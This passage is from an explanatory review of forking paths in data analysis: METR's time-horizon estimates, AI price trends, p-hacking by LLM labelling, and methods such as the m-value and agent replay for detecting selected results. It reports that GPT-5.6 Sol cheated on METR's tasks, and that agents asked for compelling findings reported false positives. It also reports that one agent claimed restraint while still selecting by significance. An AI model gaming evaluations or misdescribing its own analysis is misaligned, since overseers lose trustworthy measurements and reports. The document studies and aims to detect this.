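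If METR had published only one figure, readers' impressions of Sol would have depended heavily on which one. Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Under either of the other rules, Sol would have been far ahead of Opus 4.6. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of this review, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information.

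### Forks in the time-horizon model

METR's March study looked at choices that affect every model's horizon. It followed the discovery of a mistake in the fitting procedure, a penalty on steep curves that made all the curves slightly too shallow and raised the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent, but this corrected an error rather than replacing one defensible analysis with another.

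The study also tried alternatives to choices that METR still considers reasonable.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Fit a different type of curve | up to 35% lower |
| Use only tasks that are not public | usually within 5 to 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
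| Count tasks over 8 hours as 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower |
| Give every task equal weight | less than 10% either way |

The type of curve matters because AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The standard curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. To demonstrate this, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were better than the real ones, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

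METR then tested how well each type of curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. A curve with the same slope for every AI model did best, but several others, including the standard one, did almost as well. The data therefore give little reason to prefer one of these curves, although the choice can change the horizon by a third.

Removing the public tasks, which make up about 15 per cent of the suite, lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of tasks. All five of the suite's research-engineering tasks are public, and Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can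 influence the result.

Most of the alternatives lowered the 50 per cent horizon, so the published figures for recent models are near the top of the range. But many of them raised the 80 per cent horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, and some doubled it. An analyst who wanted to make progress look impressive could report the 50 per cent horizon from the standard curve, or the 80 per cent horizon from one of those alternatives.

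METR thinks the choice of tasks causes more uncertainty than any of these modelling choices. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and found that the trend over time was somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. Only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours had measured human times, and the other 26 relied on estimates. The choice of models may matter too, since METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases for lack of capacity.

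How much these forks matter depends on the question. In its January warning, METR put the growth in horizons at about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months. At that rate, a 40 per cent cut in a model's horizon equals less than three months of progress, so it would hardly affect a forecast for the next few years. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 16 months of progress.

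### Whether a completed task is getting cheaper

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Buyers care more about the price of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how both prices had changed for models of equal capability. The first version, dated 1 September, reported that the price per token was falling by about 40 per cent a year, while the price per task had stopped falling and might be rising.

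That comparison depended on the length of a time window. The method fits a regression to several consecutive months, keeps the price change between the last two, then moves the window forward by a month and repeats. The price per task rose with a seven-month window, but fell faster than the price per token with a 13-month window. Zhu preferred the shorter window under a rule set in advance, because the longer one left only five monthly changes.

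A revised version withdraws the finding. It gives the following estimates for the price per task up to July 2026.

| Method | Starting month | Change per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months in one regression | April 2025 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| 7-month window | September 2025 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13-month window | March 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

All three intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with either a rise or a fall. A longer window also needs more months of data to produce its first price change, so the three estimates cover different periods. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect real changes in prices rather than the method. Zhu mainly blames the token counts, which come from a single measurement of each model in July or August 2026. The study applied these counts to all earlier months, so it could not detect changes in how many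 tokens a model used over time.

The decline in the price per token is better established, but its size depends on other analytic choices. The first version ended in August 2026 and gave a fall of 52 per cent a year. The revision ends in July and gives 40 per cent. Zhu had a good reason to drop August, because only that month's prices came from a different source, and the 203 models with prices in both months showed a median change of zero. But Zhu made this choice after seeing the August result, and a rule fixed beforehand would have kept the month. This is a forking path in Gelman and Loken's sense, although Zhu disclosed it and it made the headline result less striking.

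The measure of capability mattered even more. Zhu combined scores from many benchmarks and found signs that six of the older ones might have leaked into models' training data. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models (the two versions had a correlation of 0.998), but in one analysis it reduced the annual fall in price from 59 to 32 per cent. A price index can change even when the ranking barely does, because it also depends on how far apart the models are in capability.

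Zhu also compared these results with the usual method of official statistics, which tracks the price of each existing product and found that prices fell only about 7 per cent a year. That method misses the gains when a better model goes on sale at the price of an old one. Prices adjusted for capability fell faster than prices under the usual method in 13 of 15 preregistered specifications, so the direction of the difference is much more secure than any particular rate.

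### Language models as measuring instruments

Researchers increasingly use language models to turn text into data, for example by labelling thousands of speeches as left-wing or right-wing. This adds forks before the analysis begins, such as which model to use and how to word the prompt. Suppose the school's exam included essays and a language model marked them. With three models and six prompts, there would be 18 possible sets of marks. Each set could be analysed along any of the 288 paths, making 5,184 paths.

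Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and had 18 language models redo the labelling with various prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing positions on the economy than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported.

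The best models led to wrong conclusions for 31 per cent of the hypotheses and the smallest ones for 50 per cent. Missed effects were more common than false positives. Error rates varied by task, from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for classifying ideology with some models.

The p-value's closeness to 0.05 was the strongest predictor of a wrong conclusion. Error rates approached 70 per cent near that threshold, although some of these conclusions may have changed with little change in the estimate, as in the red-card study. The type of task accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in errors that Baumann and colleagues could explain, the model's labelling accuracy for 8 per cent and the choice of prompt for less than 1 per cent.

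That last figure is compatible with another of their findings, although the two seem to conflict. By choosing among the models and a handful of reworded prompts, a researcher could get a significant result for 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real effect. The researcher could also hide 98 per cent of the real effects, and make 68 per cent of them appear significant in the wrong direction. If no wording is better than the others on average, the choice of prompt will explain almost none of the errors, but each wording can still produce different errors on a particular dataset. Refining the prompt therefore does little to reduce errors, though a dishonest researcher can try several prompts and pick one whose errors give the desired result.

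Human labels gave the best protection against false positives. The false-positive rate was about 10 per cent with only 100 human labels and no AI labels, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers mixed human and AI labels without a statistical correction. Corrections lowered the false-positive rate to the intended level but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

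### Choosing the method before the model exists

Preregistration normally works because the data do not exist yet, but a researcher who labels text with an available language model can secretly try every prompt first and preregister the one that worked. To avoid this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers choose their prompts and analysis using current models, preregister them along with the kinds of future model that would qualify, and run the study on the first qualifying model released. In their data, the median wait for such a model was about ten days.

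They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days, which should be about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if the model's answer was at least 3 percentage points too high. Most hacks that worked on one model failed on the next model released.

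| Question | Hacks that failed on the next model | All results that counted as hacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written reviews | 17 of 23 (74%) | 23 of 197 (12%) |
| Calories | 32 of 44 (73%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |

The last column shows the share of all results that qualified as hacks, counted from their published results. On the calorie question, 27 per cent of the hacks also worked on the next model, but 24 per cent of all results were hacks, so searching for a good prompt gave the researcher almost no advantage once the next model came out. On the reviews, a hack was about twice as likely as an average combination to work on the next model, so some of the advantage remained.

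The calorie test is weak, though. With 100 cases, coin tossing would score 53 per cent or more almost a third of the time, and only two of the 184 results reached 59 per cent, which Thomas and colleagues give as the threshold for p < 0.05. Many of these hacks were probably chance results that would have disappeared in any repeat. A prompt that pushes every model in the same direction would be harder to stop, and a researcher could look for one by testing prompts on several current models. Thomas and colleagues simulated a researcher who preregistered whichever combination had worked most often so far, and at least 60 per cent of those hacks still failed.

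The protocol also did not make real effects harder to find. When Thomas and colleagues built samples in which the second day was lower in calories more than half the time, the next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat with the same model.

Fixing the method in advance prevents a researcher from choosing it for its result, but the method may still not suit a model that behaves unexpectedly. METR already had a standard rule for handling cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not consider the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours robust.

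## How to detect a selected analysis

A governor who reads the school's tutoring report sees one analysis. If that analysis is defensible, she may not be able to tell from the report whether the analyst ran it first or picked it from 100. To find out, she would need to know what results other analyses of the same data give, how the analyst behaves on other data, or what the analyst did before writing the report.

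### Why selected analyses pass review

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* submitted the reports from its persona experiment, each based on one model chosen from 100, to methodological review. Reviewers received the research question, a description of the data and a summary of the chosen model, including its outcome, sample, covariates and standard errors. This is about as much information as a journal reader usually gets. The reviewers had to say whether the analysis contained an error so serious that nobody should trust its estimate as an answer to the question.

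An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86 per cent. It ran on GPT-5.4, while the analysts ran on Claude, so no model graded its own work. Its pass rate did not differ significantly between the opposed personas on any of the four questions. The overall pass rate slightly overstates how well the analysts did on their own, because another agent had already checked each submission and corrected its standard errors where necessary.

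Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then rated 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report. They did not know that an AI had produced the reports, or which persona had produced each one. Thirty-one of the 40 reports received a pass from at least two of their three reviewers.

The expert reviewers often disagreed about individual reports. Miao and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of reviewers averaged 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The reviewers passed 69 per cent of the reports on average, so two of them gave the same verdict about 60 per cent of the time. Two people who each passed 69 per cent of reports at random would agree 57 per cent of the time.

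The AI reviewer agreed with the expert majority on 28 of the 40 reports, with an AC1 of 0.52. Those two figures imply that it passed five of the nine reports that most experts failed. The pass rates are therefore better evidence that such reports get through review than that the analyses are sound.

Stricter reviewers would catch more errors, but they would still miss selection. A reviewer who sees only a model based on the stock of immigrants has no reason to fail it, even if the agent chose it because a model based on the flow of immigrants gave an unwelcome result.

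### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose comparing the reported result with those of other defensible analyses of the same data. Their measure, the m-value, is the probability that a defensible analysis drawn from a stated distribution gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. For a reported result *t*, such as a z-score,

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ *t*) and (share with a result ≥ *t*)

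The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value. An m-value holds the data fixed and varies the analysis, which is the reverse of a p-value.

Suppose 200 agents each analyse the school's data once, and all 200 analyses are defensible. The school's own analyst reports a z-score of 2.35. If only four of the 200 analyses give 2.35 or more, the upper share is 4/200, or 0.02, and the m-value is 0.04. The table compares this with three other invented cases.

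| Reported z-score | p-value | Analyses below it | Analyses above it | m-value | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.35 | 0.02 | 196 | 4 | 0.04 | Significant, but few analyses agree |
| 2.35 | 0.02 | 110 | 90 | 0.90 | Significant and typical |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 95 | 105 | 0.95 | Not significant and typical |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 3 | 197 | 0.03 | Not significant, but most analyses find more |

The last row could come from an analyst who wanted to hide an effect, which a search for suspiciously low p-values would miss.

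With only 200 analyses, an m-value of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.02, so it is hard to distinguish from 0.08. Even an exact m-value is weak evidence about a single report. If an analyst picks one analysis at random from the distribution, the m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one in twenty honest reports will have an m-value below 0.05.

The m-value will also miss many selected reports, especially when the analyst tried only a few alternatives. If an analyst draws ten analyses at random and reports the highest result, the m-value falls below 0.05 only 22 per cent of the time (1 − 0.975¹⁰), compared with 92 per cent for the highest of 100.

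### Agentic Bootstrap

Human researchers rarely record the analyses they try and discard, so nobody can usually observe the distribution that the m-value requires. Miao and colleagues estimate it with AI agents, in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes personas with opposed beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data and log every specification they fit, including those they would not have reported.
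3. An AI reviewer checks each specification and removes any with a major error.
4. The m-value is then twice the share of the remaining specifications that lie at least as far out as the reported result, on the same side.

The second step matters because a distribution of the agents' final picks would already reflect their own selection. Giving the agents opposed personas makes them try analyses that a neutral analyst might not.

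In the persona experiment, 60 agents produced the 4,392 specifications in the specification curve for the immigration question. The distribution cost about $100. That is the price of the 60 runs alone, so the figure may not include the reviews. Readers can compare every published claim on the question with the same distribution.

The middle 95 per cent of the specifications had z-scores between −5.3 and 2.9. Measured in effect sizes, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. For this question, the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than sampling did.

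Miao and colleagues next calculated m-values for 897 specifications from 42 of the human teams that had studied the same question.

| | Human specifications | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| m-value below 0.05 | 13.5% | 5% if they were random draws |
| m-value below 0.01 | 1.8% | 1% if they were random draws |
| m-value below 0.05, significant results only | 40% | 16.7% of the agents' significant results |

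Significant results tend to lie towards the ends of any distribution, so the fair comparison for the last row is between the human teams' significant results and the agents' significant results. The human teams' were still 2.4 times as likely to be in the outer 5 per cent.

Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. That is possible, but these teams had little to gain from it. The human analysts may simply have worked differently from the agents. About a fifth of their specifications used a type of model that the agents never used. The agents' specifications had also passed a review, while the paper describes no review of the human ones. A team that wrongly treated 150,000 respondents as independent could have got an extreme z-score.

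The tests also treat the 897 specifications as separate pieces of evidence, although each team contributed 21 on average. About 121 had m-values below 0.05, and a few teams with unusual methods could have produced many of them.

### Where the m-value can mislead

The m-value depends on which analyses the distribution includes. Suppose someone adds 50 analyses by agents with a strong belief in tutoring, and 20 of them give z-scores above 2.35. Now 24 of 250 analyses lie above the school's result, and its m-value rises from 0.04 to 0.19, though neither the report nor the data has changed. *Inference after coding agents* raises this objection with the example of an extremely anti-immigration persona, which could make extreme anti-immigration results look ordinary. Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value has meaning only relative to a declared distribution, and ask users to fix and publish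 the personas, prompts and model. Users still have as much freedom as someone choosing which analyses to include in a multiverse analysis, but readers can see how they used it.

Personas may also become less useful for this purpose. *Inference after coding agents* reports that the latest models seem hard to steer with personas. If so, models given opposed personas would run much the same analyses, and the distribution of results could become so narrow that too many reports would be flagged.

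To check whether their results depended on one model, Miao and colleagues rebuilt the distribution with Codex, running on GPT-5.4. The human specifications' m-values had nearly the same rank order under both distributions (rank correlation 0.93), and 93 per cent of the specifications had m-values on the same side of 0.05 in both.

The 93 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most specifications were far from the threshold. The models disagreed on about 63 specifications. If the second model also flagged about 121, each model would have cleared about a quarter of the specifications the other flagged. The check also cannot reveal habits that the two models share. Both had the same instructions to vary seven kinds of choice, so neither was likely to explore a fork outside that list.

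An unusual analysis may also be the right one. Suppose only four of the 200 agents analysing the tutoring data adjusted for last year's marks. If pupils with better marks were more likely to sign up, those four analyses would be the least biased, and they would probably have the lowest z-scores. A report based on one of them would have an m-value of about 0.04 or less, while the biased majority would look typical. *Inference after coding agents* also points out that an atypical result may still be strong evidence against its own null hypothesis.

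Finally, an analyst who expects the test can prepare for it. Anyone can spend $100 on a reference distribution, then report the most favourable result that still has an m-value above 0.05. This leaves more room for selection when defensible analyses produce a wider range of results. In the immigration data, one analyst could report a z-score of −5.2 and another a z-score of 2.8. Both results would be statistically significant, in opposite directions, and the test would flag neither.

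### Replaying the agent on other data

Florian Gunsilius, David Van Dijcke and Kaspar Wüthrich propose a more direct test in *Inference after coding agents*. Gelman and Loken could not observe what a researcher would have done with other data, but anyone with access to an AI agent can reset it and find out. The test has three steps:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's final code on each.
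2. Separate the subsamples in which that analysis gives a p-value as low as the original one, or lower, from the rest.
3. Rerun the agent from the start on some subsamples of each kind, and count how often it chooses the same analysis.

An agent that chose its analysis without regard to the result should choose it equally often in both groups. If the original p-value is *p*, and the agent chooses the same analysis in a share *a* of the favourable subsamples and a share *b* of the others, the corrected p-value is

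*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose the school's analyst reported p = 0.04, and chose the same analysis in 60 per cent of the favourable subsamples but only 15 per cent of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.144), or 0.14. If the two percentages, *a* and *b*, had been equal, the p-value would have stayed at 0.04.

To test the correction, Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 per cent of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88 per cent. The correction brought the false-positive rates close to 5 per cent.

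They also replayed agents on real data. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when that analysis was significant. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification, even though the prompt asked for the most statistically compelling result. Observing what an agent does is therefore a better way to detect selection than relying on its description of its own restraint.

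The method assumes that nobody changed the prompt after seeing results, so it does not cover a head teacher who keeps asking until she gets an answer she likes. It also requires the agent to describe its analysis accurately and to repeat the same analysis often enough for the repeats to be counted, which may not happen if the request is open-ended. Unlike the m-value, it cannot test a paper written by people.

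### What code and logs add

A log gives more direct evidence. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor was much better at recognising selected results when it had logs and code. Code alone can show that a report leaves out important choices.

Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE, published in September 2026, to find those choices. Its language models assign every line of a script either to an analytic decision or to routine work such as loading a file. They then link each decision to any sentence in the report that describes it. Next, they group identical decisions from different scripts into options, and group competing options into forks. If a model judges that one competent analyst could do both options in the same script, the options don't compete and belong to different forks.

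The case study covered 223 analyses of the soccer data, 204 by AI analysts from *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* and 19 by human teams whose scripts were available. ForkSCOPE extracted 3,946 decisions, about 18 per analysis, and reduced them to 777 options at 317 forks. Most forks appeared in few analyses. Only 17 were pivotal, meaning at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and the analysts were split over which option to choose.

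From the written reports alone, ForkSCOPE could recover about 64 per cent of the decisions in the code for the AI analyses and 53 per cent of those for the human ones. Only 7 to 9 per cent of decisions were not mentioned at all, so much of the shortfall probably came from descriptions too vague to identify the choice. That share roughly doubled when a different model did the reading, and Balaji and colleagues have not established which model's reading is more accurate.

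A report can easily leave out how the standard errors were calculated, and the omission could matter a great deal. Across these AI analyses, that choice was the fork most strongly associated with the verdict. When Balaji and colleagues tested their predictions on analyses left out of the fitting, 36 forks together explained about 29 per cent of the variation in verdicts. The same forks explained only 8 per cent of the variation in odds ratios. In other experiments, too, the verdict was easier to change than the estimate. But nobody assigned the choices in the AI analyses at random, so the associations may partly reflect other choices that tended to accompany them.

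ForkSCOPE's map is reliable for common forks and less so for rare ones. A second build from scratch reproduced all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached, but the total number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317 on identical input. The case study cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis. This is more than twice the cost of running an agent in the persona experiment, so checking analyses can cost more than producing them.

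A map of influential forks would also help someone looking for a favourable path, so Balaji and colleagues designed the viewer to show how much each fork matters but not which options raise or lower the result.

ForkSCOPE works from the final script and report, so it can find a choice that the report omits but may miss an entire analysis that the agent ran and deleted. A full log of the run would show that analysis, but a user could run the agent ten times and publish only the log of the most favourable run. Preventing this would require a record that covers every run and that the user cannot edit.

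### Publishing the prompts and the spread

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu propose in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should disclose the exact prompts, "on par with code and data", and report results from many specifications rather than one.

Their experiments support disclosing prompts, because asking an agent to find support for a hypothesis changed far more verdicts than telling it that the hypothesis was plausible. Disclosure would expose a request for significant results, but not a user who gave neutral instructions and discarded the runs with unwelcome answers. The proposal therefore also requires users to publish the whole spread, so that a favourable run appears beside the others. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that AI analysts may share blind spots and that their spread may differ from that of human analysts, so even complete reporting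 could leave out important alternatives.

A wide spread of results may also leave the reader unsure what to conclude. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on Gelman's blog, Jessica Hullman describes asking Claude Code to reproduce one of her papers and vary the main analytic decisions. It summarised the results by the share of specifications that were significant. Hullman objects that this share has no clear meaning, because only one process generated the data and specifications "are not draws from a probability distribution".

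The m-value partly answers this objection, because Agentic Bootstrap draws its specifications from a distribution. However, that distribution describes what a particular set of agents tends to do, so the m-value can show that a report is unusual by their standards but not how likely the effect is to be real.

A wide spread of results can be hard to interpret. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents reanalyse 324 published finance papers based on 13 natural experiments, such as changes in stock-market rules that affected only some companies. To prevent selection by the agents, one agent fixed each paper's set of specifications before any agent estimated an alternative, and no agent checked its own work. On average, 68 per cent of a paper's specifications gave an effect in the published direction, but only 25 per cent also had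 a p-value below 0.10.

Support for the claims fell as the analysis moved away from the published one. Among claims whose main estimate the agents could reproduce, the paper's own specification supported the claim 81 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for specifications that differed in one choice and 47 per cent for those that differed in three or more. Selection would produce this pattern, because a result picked for its significance should weaken when anything changes. Good judgment would also produce it, if the authors had chosen the best specification and most of the alternatives were worse. The agents' limitations may also have lowered the figures. They reproduced only 42 per cent of the main estimates, and usually had to rebuild the data because the authors' files were not available.

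Gao and Xiao warn against expecting a credible finding to hold in every defensible specification. Referees who demand this may encourage authors to report only the checks that pass. This may already happen. An agent picked the four to six choices in each paper that most threatened the paper's claim, and the papers' authors had said nothing about 42 per cent of those choices.

A spread of results is more useful when it shows which choice to examine. In 50 of the 306 finance papers that reported an effect in a particular direction, whether the claim held depended on a single choice. It held in at least half of the specifications under one option and in no more than a tenth under another. A reader of one of these papers can ignore the overall percentage and ask whether the authors had a good reason for that choice.
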